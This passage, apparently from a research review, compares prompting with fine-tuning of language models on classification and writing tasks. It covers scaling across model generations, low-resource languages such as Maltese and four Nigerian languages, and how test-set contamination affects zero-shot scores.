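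An earlier team had trained a support vector machine, a classical classifier far smaller than GPT-4o, on about 5,000 answers from the same survey. Its median F1 over the categories was 0.83. GPT-4o reached at most 0.72 with prompting and 0.88 with fine-tuning. The test items were not identical, but much as in the patient messages, the larger model adds about 5 points once there are several thousand labels.

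Šuppa and Kopčan provide something close to a matched comparison for a model newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. They gave Qwen3.8-27B the optimised questions they had developed for Jev and fitted a logistic regression to its answers, using the same labelled data as for fine-tuning. This closed a median of 65% of the gap between Qwen's own zero-shot score and the published method. Fine-tuning the model closed 97%, measured from Jev's zero-shot score. The two percentages are only roughly comparable because they have different starting points and the questions were developed for Jev, but fine-tuning evidently still had an advantage in late 2026.

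### Giving both methods the same examples

In most of these comparisons, the fine-tuned model has also learned from far more examples. A narrower question is whether the same set of examples helps a model more in the prompt or as training data.

Earlier researchers had argued that prompted models perform better on unfamiliar data than fine-tuned ones, but they had compared GPT-3 with RoBERTa-large, which is 500 times smaller. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023), Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven OPT models from Meta, all trained on the same data and ranging from 125 million to 30 billion weights. They gave each model 16 labelled examples, either in the prompt or as training data, and ran the experiment with ten different sets of examples.

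Two of the tasks, RTE and MNLI, ask whether one sentence follows from another. On new items from the same datasets, the methods performed similarly at every model size. The out-of-domain test was HANS, which contains pairs of sentences that use the same words but differ in meaning. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer", but a model that relies on overlapping words would conclude that it does. The table shows fine-tuning's lead on HANS in points.

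| Fine-tuned model | Prompted model | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 30 billion | −9 | −7 |
| 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Prompting scores 7 to 9 points higher when the models differ in size, but fine-tuning leads by about as much when both models have 6.7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The difference in size could therefore entirely explain the earlier conclusion about unfamiliar data.

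At 30 billion weights, however, fine-tuning no longer has the advantage, so a forecast based on results up to 13 billion would have been wrong for a model little more than twice as large. Mosbach and colleagues nevertheless conclude that fine-tuning outperforms prompting out of domain at 30 billion. Their main plots support this, but for those plots they chose among versions saved during training by using scores on the out-of-domain test itself. For the table, they used in-domain scores, which are all that most users would have. They also found that 50 labelled out-of-domain examples were enough to pick a good version, so a user willing to label that many could get some of the benefit.

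OPT models are long out of date and were not trained to follow instructions, and newer models may have seen MNLI because it is public. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, avoided the risk that models had already seen the data by writing grammars that generate strings of digits or other tokens. One symbol, for example, becomes either "3 1" or "1 2 3" with equal probability, and higher-level rules combine such pieces into long strings. The models saw example strings without instructions, either in the prompt or as training data. The researchers then tested whether a model gave a higher probability to new valid strings than to strings with a single edit that broke the grammar.

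This study tests learning from examples, not zero-shot prompting, but it controls the data more tightly than any of the text studies. Across 18 models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, fine-tuning usually did better than putting examples in the prompt on the language the models had learned, and its lead grew with the number of examples. With about 512 strings, every fine-tuned model reached a ROC-AUC above 0.99, whatever its size. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, family averages ranged from 0.59 to 0.78, and neither size nor release date reliably predicted the score. Llama 2 7B did better than the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and Mistral 7B did better than Mistral 12B.

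When Ghosh and colleagues changed the rules of the grammar after training, the two methods did equally well, but both handled only the smallest change. On MNLI and its out-of-domain test, they found that fine-tuning did better, as Mosbach and colleagues had found for most of the larger model sizes. The out-of-domain result therefore seems to depend on the kind of change as well as on the model, and neither study supports a general rule.

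### Will the next model close the gap?

A defender of prompting can object to any negative result on the grounds that the model is obsolete, and the objection is often fair. A recent paper does not always test a recent model: *Best of Both Worlds* (October 2026) still compares a fine-tuned RoBERTa with GPT-3.5. Small prompted models have also done so much worse than larger ones on some tasks that nobody should treat their failures as limits of prompting in general.

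If every negative result could be dismissed because a larger or newer model might do better, no evidence could ever count against prompting. That possibility has to be tested by trying successive models on the same task. Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this at the payments company Visa in *VRLLM*. The task is to classify a card transaction from hundreds of fields written out as text. Visa does not disclose what the rare positive class is. They prompted several generations of leading models and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on billions of labelled transactions.

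One measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises how well a model ranks positive transactions above negative ones. It rose with each generation of prompted models, and GPT-6 Astra scored well above its predecessors. The other measure is the share of positive transactions a model catches at the false-alarm rate Visa has chosen for its operations. The fine-tuned model caught 38.3%, and every prompted model caught 0%.

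The zeros may exaggerate the gap between the prompted models and the fine-tuned one. The prompted models were tested on only 10,000 transactions, 9,000 of them negative, while the fine-tuned model's figure comes from a much larger test set. Visa keeps its false-alarm rate secret, but if it were one in 10,000, a single negative transaction with the top score would use up the whole allowance. GPT-6 Astra gave only 266 different scores to the 10,000 transactions, so ties near the top are likely. A model could improve considerably and still score zero on this measure, so the steady rise in ranking quality is more informative for a forecast, though it does not show when, or whether, a prompted model would catch up.

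The usual reply to the obsolescence argument is that fine-tuned models improve too, and Šuppa and Kopčan's results support this. With the same 500 training labels, fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B was significantly better than the best encoder on 9 of 13 configurations and worse on none. Comparing a 2026 prompted model with a 2019 encoder is therefore the same mistake as comparing a new fine-tuned model with GPT-3.5.

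The gap between prompting and fine-tuning may not stay the same as models grow. Ghosh and colleagues expect prompting to improve above 13 billion weights but say their conclusion will still hold because fine-tuning will improve as well. Their own results make that reasoning doubtful, since size helped prompting in some model families but did little for fine-tuning, which was already above 0.99 with enough strings. If fine-tuning has reached its maximum score and prompting is still improving, the gap must shrink, though fine-tuning can stay ahead. This may be how the two methods came to be nearly tied on film reviews, where both now score about 98%.

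Results on a different gap show that a gap can persist or nearly close in newer models. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge whether a given answer is acceptable with how well they list all the acceptable answers. Moving from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 at 14 billion weights improved both abilities but did not close the gap. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 each nearly closed it on one of two simple kinds of problem but not on the other, and both still had a large gap on code.

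### Which conclusions carry over to a new model?

To judge whether a newer model will narrow the gap with fine-tuning, it helps more to know the cause of the gap than its size. If a prompted model fails because it garbles the output format or misreads a long instruction, a later model will probably do better, as the 70B Llama did on the patient messages. If it fails because the annotators followed a convention that the prompt doesn't mention, even a more capable model can only guess the convention, unless the dataset was in its training data. Unstated conventions seem to explain part of GPT-4o's trouble with non-answers and many of the errors on Banking77 and on hateful posts.

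The benefit of fine-tuning a given model on labels is therefore the most durable of these findings. It appears in models with 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights, in GPT-4o and in Qwen3.8-27B, on tasks where a research team had defined the categories and there were hundreds or thousands of labels. Fine-tuning has no reliable advantage when there are only a few labels and the prompted model gets them too. With 16 examples each, fine-tuned and prompted OPT models did about equally well on new items from the same datasets, and on HANS fine-tuning was clearly ahead only at 6.7 and 13 billion weights. None of these studies fine-tuned a leading model of late 2026, so the size of the benefit for those models is unknown.

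Model size also mattered less after fine-tuning at Visa. A Llama model with 3 billion weights learned faster than one with 1 billion, but the smaller model made up much of the difference after more than 100 million transactions. A model with 0.1 billion weights stopped improving much earlier, so there is a limit to how small the model can be.

Whether a small fine-tuned model beats a large prompted one depends on both models, so results carry over much less well to other models. El Assadi and colleagues still found trained classifiers ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on most classification tasks in August 2026, but that result, unlike the benefit of labels, needs rechecking with each generation of models.

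Good results from prompting may also not last, because the model can become unavailable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models named in its study were no longer available to query on 17 August 2026. A bank whose prompt works well today may have to move it to another model within a year, and the comparisons of Haiku with Sonnet and of Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 show that the replacement can be worse at the same task. If the bank downloads an open model, it can keep the version it tested.

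## Do results in English carry over to other languages?

Most of the comparisons so far used English text, and the rest were mainly in German and French. A bank in Malta or Nigeria may receive messages in languages that appear far less in models' training data. That makes both prompting and fine-tuning harder, so the result could shift in favor of either method.

### What changes with the language

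Models learn a language from pretraining text, and most languages have little of it. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), every model scored higher in English than it did on average across 14 African languages, and scores tended to be higher in languages with more available text.

Splitting text into tokens adds to the problem. The tokenizer, the software that does this, has a fixed vocabulary built mostly from well-resourced languages. If a script is missing from that vocabulary, the tokenizer splits the text into single bytes, the units in which computers store characters, which carry almost no meaning on their own. *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs* (Li, Zhao and Scarton, 2025) measured the effect in 20 languages. With a DeepSeek model, text in Santali, an Indian language with its own script, takes about 12 times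 as many tokens as its English translation, and Kazakh takes about three times as many. Solved examples in a prompt therefore cost more and fill the available space sooner.

Training to follow instructions is also mostly in English. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a project that adapts models to 20 African languages, describes the shortage of good instruction data in those languages as a bottleneck. A model may understand a language fairly well and still respond badly to an instruction in it.

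Encoders also need pretraining text and a vocabulary for the language, and labels are scarce. The Maltese sentiment dataset below has 595 training sentences, compared with 25,000 reviews in IMDB. English scores can't show which method loses more performance in other languages.

### Maltese: 55 prompted models and three small rivals

Micallef and Borg (2025), in *MELABenchv1*, ran the most thorough comparison for a single low-resource language (one with little text or labelled data for training). Maltese is an official language of the European Union. They prompted 55 open models with 300 million to 15 billion weights on 11 tasks, of which five require the model to write Maltese. The fine-tuned rivals were BERTu, an encoder with 126 million weights pretrained only on Maltese, the multilingual encoder mBERT with 179 million, and mT5-Small, a multilingual model with 300 million weights that can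 write text. Two tasks have no training set, so the comparison covers nine:

| Task | Training examples | Best prompted, no examples | Best prompted, one example | Best fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 595 | 78.5 | 86.5 | 100.0 |
| Topic of Wikimedia sentences | 701 | 60.9 | 74.3 | 84.9 |
| Topic of Bible verses | 860 | 34.2 | 31.9 | 77.5 |
| News categories | 10,784 | 36.1 | 25.9 | 58.3 |
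| Subjects of EU laws | 17,521 | 18.5 | 16.4 | 67.1 |
| Translation from English | 1,000,000 | 56.6 | 60.4 | 75.9 |
| Turning data into sentences | 13,211 | 36.0 | 41.2 | 31.6 |
| Summaries of EU laws | 940 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 42.5 |
| News headlines | 17,782 | 27.6 | 28.0 | 28.1 |

(The first five rows show macro F1. The others measure overlap with a reference text, in characters for translation and data, and in words for summaries and headlines.)

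Prompting did clearly worse than fine-tuning on seven of the nine tasks, even though the table shows the best of 55 models, chosen after the results were known. The two nearly tied on headlines. The prompted model Aya-101 won at turning data into sentences, but the fine-tuned model was at a disadvantage because its training data came from error-prone machine translation. Micallef and Borg, however, name sentiment as the only task on which any prompted model beat a baseline.

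mT5's perfect score on sentiment is hard to believe, since BERTu scored 83.0 and mBERT 64.7 with the same 595 training sentences. Micallef and Borg suggest that the task is simple, but that does not explain why only mT5 got a perfect score. A leak or a scoring fault seems more likely. Without that score, Aya-101 with one example would have beaten the best fine-tuned model.

### What the appendices add

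The prompts help to explain some of the low scores. Micallef and Borg used one template per task, and the templates for topics do not list the possible topics. The one for Bible verses also has an extra "is" before the verse. The software read the answer by comparing the probabilities of the labels, which can give a different answer from the one the model would have written. But prompting had an advantage where a text can have several labels, because the software took as many labels from the prompted model as the correct answer contains.

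Some models scored exactly zero on writing tasks. EuroLLM Instruct, with 9 billion weights, scored 0.0 on translation without an example and 60.4 with one, the best result of all. Gemma 2 Instruct went from 0.0 to 36.7. A model cannot learn Maltese from one example, so those zeros must come mainly from failing to produce the expected kind of output. Micallef and Borg attribute the near-zero scores to the difficulty of the language, but that cannot be the main reason for these two models' zeros.

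They trained each encoder with five seeds but mT5 only once per task, so the baseline for each writing task comes from a single run. That matters little for the 35-point gap on summaries, but it could determine the ranking on headlines.

Another appendix reports a small test of ChatGPT 4o on 100 items from each of four writing tasks. ChatGPT scored lower than mT5 on translation (69.7 against 75.9), almost twice as high on turning data into sentences (61.8 against 31.6) and about the same on headlines (32.1 against 32.2, measured in characters). The fourth task has no baseline. These mixed results do not fit the general conclusion that "prompted models consistently lag behind smaller fine-tuned models", which describes open models with up to 15 billion weights. Micallef and Borg did not test ChatGPT on classification, where most of the large gaps are, because they could not get the label probabilities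 their scoring method needs.

### Exposure to Maltese

Prompted models scored higher if their pretraining or instruction training included Maltese, and highest if both did. Larger models also scored higher when all the models were included. When Micallef and Borg removed those known to have been trained on Maltese, larger models no longer had an advantage, and among instruction-trained models the smaller ones scored higher.

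However, only three of the 55 models had instruction training in Maltese, and one of them scored 24.1% on a reading test with four options, no better than guessing. Instruction training in other languages also helped a great deal. The largest mT5 scored 29.3% on the reading test, while mT0, the same model after instruction training without Maltese, scored 81.7%. Gemma 2 Instruct scored higher, at 83.9%, but its developers do not disclose its training languages, so it is not part of the analysis of exposure.

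Exposure to a language in pretraining also matters for fine-tuned models. Trained on the same labels, BERTu beat mBERT by 30 points on Bible verses and by 6 on EU laws, which have 20 times as many training examples. Pretraining in Maltese seems to have partly made up for the shortage of labels for the verses. A researcher who had fine-tuned only mBERT would have found that fine-tuning had a much smaller lead over prompting on the verses.

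*AfriqueLLM* shows that models can get more exposure to a language after their initial pretraining. Its developers continued the pretraining of several models on 26 billion tokens, mixing African languages with code, mathematics and synthetic text. Qwen 3 had little support for these languages beforehand but gave the best results afterwards. Toukmaji and Flanigan (2025), in *Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?*, had less success with three older, mainly English models. After further training on one of five other languages, the models did worse than the originals when the prompt included solved examples, and they followed the required answer format less often. Toukmaji and Flanigan attribute this to forgetting. They did not fine-tune on labelled examples of any task, so their result is not evidence against supervised fine-tuning.

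### The language of the instruction

The instruction can be in a different language from the text. Micallef and Borg repeated their tests with Maltese templates, translated by machine and corrected by a native speaker, and scores usually fell. Some of the largest drops were in models whose instruction training included Maltese, because that training had paired Maltese examples with English instructions.

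ChatGPT 4o lost almost six points on two tasks when the instruction was in Maltese. With one solved example in the prompt, no task's score differed by more than two points between instruction languages. The example presumably makes the task clear whatever the language of the instruction.

Newer models may be less sensitive to the language of the instructions. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and two decision models, Jev and one from OpenAI, on social-media posts in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. All three models received Italian instructions in the main test. Switching the instructions to the language of each post changed the results by less than one point. All five languages are well-resourced, so the result does not show whether GPT-6 Luna would follow Maltese instructions equally well.

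Another option is to have the model reason in English and translate its answer back. In *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) tried this with eight models in Kazakh and Mongolian. The method added 2.2 to 4.3 points for bilingual models and nothing for mainly English ones. The test had 50 questions, so those gains amount to about one or two questions. The gap between English and the other two languages was much larger, at 13.8 to 16.7 points.

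A model may score higher with instructions in English, but researchers have to give the instructions in Maltese to find out how well it works for people who write only Maltese.

### Which claims the limitations affect

Micallef and Borg list five kinds of limitation, which weaken different conclusions:

| Limitation | Claim it affects |
|---|---|
| Few models trained on Maltese, none above 15 billion weights, and commercial models only in a small side test | That fine-tuning beats prompting in Maltese, whatever the model. The effect of exposure also rests on few models. |
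| Mostly topic classification and translation, with text from news, EU documents and Wikimedia, and training sets of very different sizes | That fine-tuning wins on Maltese tasks in general. Nothing here resembles a customer's message to a bank. |
| Ready-made templates and at most one solved example | The size of the gap, since better prompts could narrow it. |
| Exposure recorded as yes or no, without the amount or quality of text or the kind of training | That exposure itself is the main cause of better scores. |
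| Public test data that models may have seen in training | That the best prompted scores reflect skill in Maltese. |

The last limitation would tend to raise the prompted scores, so it cannot explain why prompting scored lower than fine-tuning. It could explain some of the apparent benefit of exposure to Maltese, because a model trained on Maltese may also have been trained on the tasks being tested. Translation is often the only Maltese task in instruction training, which may have helped Aya-101 on translation.

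The study also compares how much computation the two methods use. Fine-tuning BERTu takes about as much as labelling 2,600 texts with the largest mT0, and the fine-tuned model then labels each text with less than a hundredth of the computation mT0 needs. This comparison leaves out the work of labelling training data and the computation used to pretrain BERTu. Someone must label data and pretrain a similar model before this method can be used in another language.

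### Four Nigerian languages

Larger commercial models give a different picture. Kalejaiye, Beyene and colleagues (2025), in *Ibom NLP*, tested them on Anaang, Efik, Ibibio and Oro, four languages of southern Nigeria. Linguists translated sentences that already had one of seven topic labels in English. This gave 701 training and 204 test sentences in each language. The table shows accuracy:

| | English | Anaang | Efik | Ibibio | Oro | Average of the four |
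|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfroXLMR-61L, fine-tuned | 90.4 | 69.6 | 71.3 | 66.6 | 66.5 | 68.5 |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned | 91.8 | 65.0 | 57.5 | 54.9 | 46.1 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no examples | 87.8 | 70.1 | 76.5 | 74.0 | 51.0 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 20 examples | 88.7 | 73.5 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 65.2 | 74.8 |
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 89.2 | 60.8 | 44.1 | 42.1 | 50.0 | 49.3 |

Scores in English were a poor guide to scores in the Nigerian languages. GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher than Gemini in English but almost 19 points lower in the Nigerian languages. Among the encoders, XLM-R beat AfroXLMR-61L in English but trailed it by 13 points in those languages, because AfroXLMR-61L had further pretraining on African languages. Fine-tuning could therefore appear to win or lose by more than ten points, depending on which encoder and prompted model a researcher chose.

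Kalejaiye and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does better than zero-shot prompting, but their averages for the encoders leave out Anaang. With all four languages included, the best encoder leads Gemini by an average of only 0.6 points. Gemini scored higher in three languages, by 0.5, 5.2 and 7.4 points, and 15.5 points lower in Oro. With 204 test sentences, the margin of error on each difference is about nine points, so only the difference in Oro is clearly more than chance. Oro belongs to a different branch of the language family from the other three.

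With 20 labelled examples in the prompt, Gemini outperformed the encoder in three languages and nearly matched it in Oro. Five examples did not help GPT-4.1.

Evaluation also becomes less reliable when few people and tools can judge the output. In translation from Efik into English, Gemini with ten examples scored higher than a fine-tuned translation model on an automatic measure of character overlap, 35.3 to 32.0. But native speakers who judged 50 translations rated the fine-tuned model higher, 71 to 51. For Oro, the raters disagreed so much with one another that Kalejaiye and colleagues dropped their ratings.

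### When the model barely knows the language

Fine-tuning can fail as well. Li and colleagues tested three models with 2 to 7 billion weights on the same kind of topic task and chose 20 languages that these models handle poorly. They fine-tuned with IA3, a low-compute method that trains a small set of scaling factors. They also tried a prompt that contained one similar sentence from the training set with its English translation, but not its topic. The table shows the accuracy of DeepSeek, the largest of the three. Always choosing the most common topic would give an accuracy of 0.25.

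| Language | Ordinary prompt | Fine-tuned | Prompt with one translated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santali | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| N'Ko | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Tamasheq | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Tigrinya | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Dzongkha | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Kazakh | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Urdu | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

In the first three languages, fine-tuning on about 700 labelled sentences barely helped, and the translated sentence helped more. In the other four, fine-tuning worked better. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to overfitting, where a model learns its training examples without learning anything that applies to new ones. Overfitting was worst in languages where the tokenizer split the script into bytes and the model also predicted text poorly.

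The failure depends on the model as well as the language. On Santali, fine-tuning brought Llama 3.2 to 0.27 and Gemma 2 to 0.61. Before fine-tuning, the two predicted Santali text about equally well, but Gemma needs less than half as many tokens to encode it. The difference in vocabulary may therefore explain the gap in scores, though the models differ in other ways too.

When Li and colleagues picked the translated sentence at random, accuracy in the first three languages fell back to between 0.10 and 0.15. The model probably got the topic from the English translation of a similar sentence, so its success does not mean that it learned Santali. The method is still useful, but it requires a collection of sentences to search and somebody to translate them.

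They also tried translating each word. In Dzongkha, this raised DeepSeek's score from 0.13 to 0.62, well above fine-tuning. They had no translation system for N'Ko and Santali, so they matched words using the English versions of the test sentences. This matching can leak the answer, and they exclude those scores from their overall comparison. Their results with translated sentences contain an error. The scores for Gemma 2 are identical to those for Llama 3.2 in all 20 languages, so the evidence for that technique comes from two models, not three.

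### Evidence from 2026

In *Nsanku*, Moore, Owusu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on translating Bible verses in 43 Ghanaian languages paired with English. They used only zero-shot prompts and no fine-tuned baseline, so their study cannot show whether prompting or fine-tuning is better. It does show that scores varied almost as much by language as by model. The gap between the best and worst models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Mistral model) was 14.9 points averaged over languages, while the gap between the best and worst languages was 14.1 points averaged over models.

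Siwu has few speakers, but it came first, ahead of the much more widely spoken Twi. Some models may have seen the Siwu Bible in training, or its translation may be easier to match. Twi came first on another of the study's measures. Moore and colleagues stress that no model combined high scores with consistency across languages, but they define consistency as a small spread in scores, which a model can achieve by doing badly in every language.

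Fine-tuned models still beat newer commercial systems in one comparison. *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models decide which Wikipedia sentences need a citation, in 18 languages. Encoders and fine-tuned models with 8 billion weights beat prompted GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three levels of language resources. A lack of text in the language cannot be the main reason, because fine-tuning also won in the high-resource group. The labels record where Wikipedia editors had placed citations, and models learn that habit better from examples than from an instruction.

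On emotion datasets in the five European languages, the three best zero-shot systems, including GPT-6 Luna, scored on average about one point below an encoder fine-tuned on the same dataset, though the true gap could be four or five points. On individual datasets, the gap was as large as 22 points, and which method scored higher varied.

### What a sample of languages must contain

A claim about low-resource languages in general rests on a sample of languages, so the number of languages tested matters as well as the number of sentences. If the four Nigerian languages were a random sample, the 95% interval for the encoder's average lead over zero-shot Gemini would run from about −16 to +17 points. More test sentences in the same four languages would hardly narrow it. Even this interval is too narrow, because three of the four languages are closely related and likely to give similar results.

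The sample also has to include the languages the claim is about. Quaremba and colleagues could use only languages with enough high-quality Wikipedia articles, and they gave every language 5,000 labelled training sentences. Their low-resource group includes Norwegian, which has over 1,400 high-quality articles. A result for Norwegian is weak evidence about N'Ko, which barely appears in a model's training data. To support a general claim, a study needs several languages at each level of exposure in training, from different families and scripts, including some that the models hardly know.

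Testing every language on translations of the same sentences is useful because only the language changes. But people writing in Efik may choose different subjects and words from those in a translated English article. Quaremba and colleagues trained models on English and tested them in other languages, and accuracy was about 20 points lower on real sentences than on translated ones. A sound study would therefore use both kinds of text.

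Researchers must also decide what an average should represent. The encoder leads zero-shot Gemini by 0.6 points when each Nigerian language counts equally, but Gemini leads by more than 4 points when the languages are weighted by number of speakers (about 3.7 million for Ibibio, 3.5 million for Efik, 1.4 million for Anaang and 0.4 million for Oro). The equal average describes results for a typical language, while the weighted one describes results for a typical speaker. A bank whose customers speak Oro needs the Oro score rather than either average.

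## Had the zero-shot model already been trained on the task?

A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples, but the model may have been trained on thousands of them. Many of the test sets in these comparisons have been public for years, and developers can include them, deliberately or accidentally, when they gather web text or labelled examples for instruction training. The "zero-shot" model would then have learned from labels too, and its score would no longer show how well a model can do the task from an instruction alone.

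### What the model may have seen

A model could have met Banking77, or something like it, in any of these ways:

| Exposure in training | On Banking77 | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Test items with their answers | "How do I locate my card?" next to "card_arrival" | Higher on those items only |
| Labelled examples of the task | Queries from the training set with their intents | Higher on any messages labelled by the same conventions |
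| Practice on tasks of the same format | Other texts to sort into a list of options | Somewhat higher on many tasks |

Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define contamination narrowly, as leaked information that points to the correct label of at least one test item. By that definition, neither training on Banking77's training set nor reading the test queries without their intents is contamination. They add that earlier training on a task may still break the assumption behind "zero-shot". Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, named this wider problem task contamination, the presence of training examples for the task in a model's pretraining data.

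Developers have documented all of these. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that including complete test sets late in the training of a family of English and French models substantially affected the final scores. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes FLAN, an instruction-training recipe that turns training examples from 62 public datasets into instructions with answers. Flan-T5, which Edwards and Camacho-Collados prompted without examples, is named after that recipe. Developers can also prepare a model for a test without using any of its items. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers trained a classifier to find documents that resemble benchmark questions and kept the top 10% of the text for pretraining.

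If a model had memorised Banking77's test queries, its score would overstate how well it sorts a bank's new queries. If it had learned from the training set, it would also do well on new queries, provided the bank distinguishes lost cards from late ones as Banking77's annotators did. Practice at choosing a category from a list would help whatever categories the bank uses.

As Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, most developers publish no figures on the overlap between training and test data, so outsiders can rarely find out which of these happened.

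### Datasets released before and after the training data

Comparing datasets by release date can get around this. A model cannot have learned from a dataset that did not exist when its developers collected the training data, so if exposure raises scores, models should do worse on datasets released after that.

Li and Flanigan tested this on 12 models released between 2020 and 2023, from GPT-3 to LLaMA, and 16 classification datasets. The dataset was older than the model's training data in 136 of the 192 model-dataset pairs and newer in the other 56. For each pair, they checked whether the model beat the majority baseline, which is the accuracy from always giving the most common label. Without solved examples in the prompt, models beat it in 67 of the 136 pairs with older datasets (49%) and 7 of the 56 with newer ones (13%). With a few examples, the shares were about two thirds and one fifth.

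In five of the newer pairs, the model could write examples of the task on request, which Li and Flanigan took as a sign that it had seen the task in training. In the other 51, only one model scored significantly above the baseline.

The difference is large, and exposure could explain it, but newer datasets might also be harder. Li and Flanigan tested this with fine-tuned models and found no relation between their accuracy and a dataset's release year. But a task can be easy to learn from examples and still hard to work out from an instruction, which causes many of the gaps between prompting and fine-tuning. For example, FOMC, one of the newer datasets, involves judging whether a statement from the US central bank is "hawkish" or "dovish", a less familiar distinction than the one between good and bad film reviews.

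Some scores are too low to be explained by the task's difficulty. The original GPT-3 got 0.3% of SST-2's excerpts right without examples in the prompt and 91.7% with them, so without them it was evidently not answering in the expected form. The seven open models had similar trouble. Without examples, five of them scored below 5% on two datasets of news sentences. None beat the baseline on any of the seven datasets from 2021 or later, whether the dataset came out before or after the model's training data, so exposure cannot explain these failures.

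The mix of models also differs. The four with the oldest training data supply half of the newer pairs (28 of 56) but only about a quarter of the older ones (36 of 136). Models may also have seen a dataset before its release. FOMC's creators tested it on GPT-3 models before releasing it, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI then used those queries in training, which would make the measured difference too small.

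Their more direct evidence shows that some models had been exposed to the tasks in training, but not how much this raised scores. They found eight examples of the SST-2 task in the instruction data of Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, and Alpaca scored 14.6 points higher than LLaMA on SST-2. But Alpaca also gained 24.2 points over LLaMA on a dataset for which they found no examples. The clearest evidence of exposure comes from Spider, a test of writing database queries, where some models exactly reproduced queries from the dataset, including table names that were not in the prompt.

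### The same test on newer models

Several later studies tested whether models from 2025 and 2026 score lower on material published after their training cutoffs. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) shows why the results are hard to interpret. It used o4-mini to turn theorems from mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 problems. Eight models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored an average of 2.2 points higher on problems from papers published after their cutoffs than on problems from earlier papers.

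On fill-in-the-blank questions made from the papers' abstracts, however, three older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower when the abstracts came from after their cutoffs. Three newer models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower, which may be due to chance. Rewriting programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a test known for a clear drop after the cutoff, also removed most of that drop. A model can therefore have read the source of a question and still show no drop if the question's wording is far enough from the original, so the absence of a drop is weak evidence that the model hadn't trained on the test's material.

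*ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, found that 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions from sources newer than their training data as on older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.5% on the newer questions and 59.6% on the older ones. Exposure to the older sources would have produced the opposite pattern, so the newer questions are probably easier or too few to give a reliable score (GPT-5.4 had only three). Either could hide an effect of exposure. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rediscover published research findings, compared tasks of similar difficulty and found no consistent advantage for older papers, but its scores varied too much to rule out a moderate one.

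Exposure had a much clearer effect on a test that depends on facts. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) asked 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for the probabilities of events from a prediction market. The large commercial models led the small open ones by 35.8% on the full set, but by 8.9% on events decided after every model's cutoff. The commercial models mostly had later cutoffs, so their training data could have included more of the outcomes. These answers could have leaked through news reports, which do not contain labels like "card_arrival".

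None of these studies repeats Li and Flanigan's comparison of whole classification datasets, so they do not show how much labelled examples in the training data raise current models' zero-shot classification scores.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, try to cancel the effect of exposure instead of detecting it, by fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing it. They consider preparation for a test acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which organisers did not ban and which became normal for everyone.

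They tested 56 base models, which had no separate instruction training, with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. To compare models trained before and after November 2023, they fitted this formula:

accuracy = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*.

*C* is the computation used in pretraining, *c* is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and *r* is the accuracy of guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead for the same amount of computation. The table gives that lead in points:

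| Test | Models as released | After the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | within 1.5 of zero |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | within 1.5 of zero |

For the multiple-choice tests, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. Models with more pretraining computation still scored higher afterwards. In a separate comparison, the researchers fine-tuned only the older models and compared them with their original versions. The fine-tuned versions led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' leads over the older ones.

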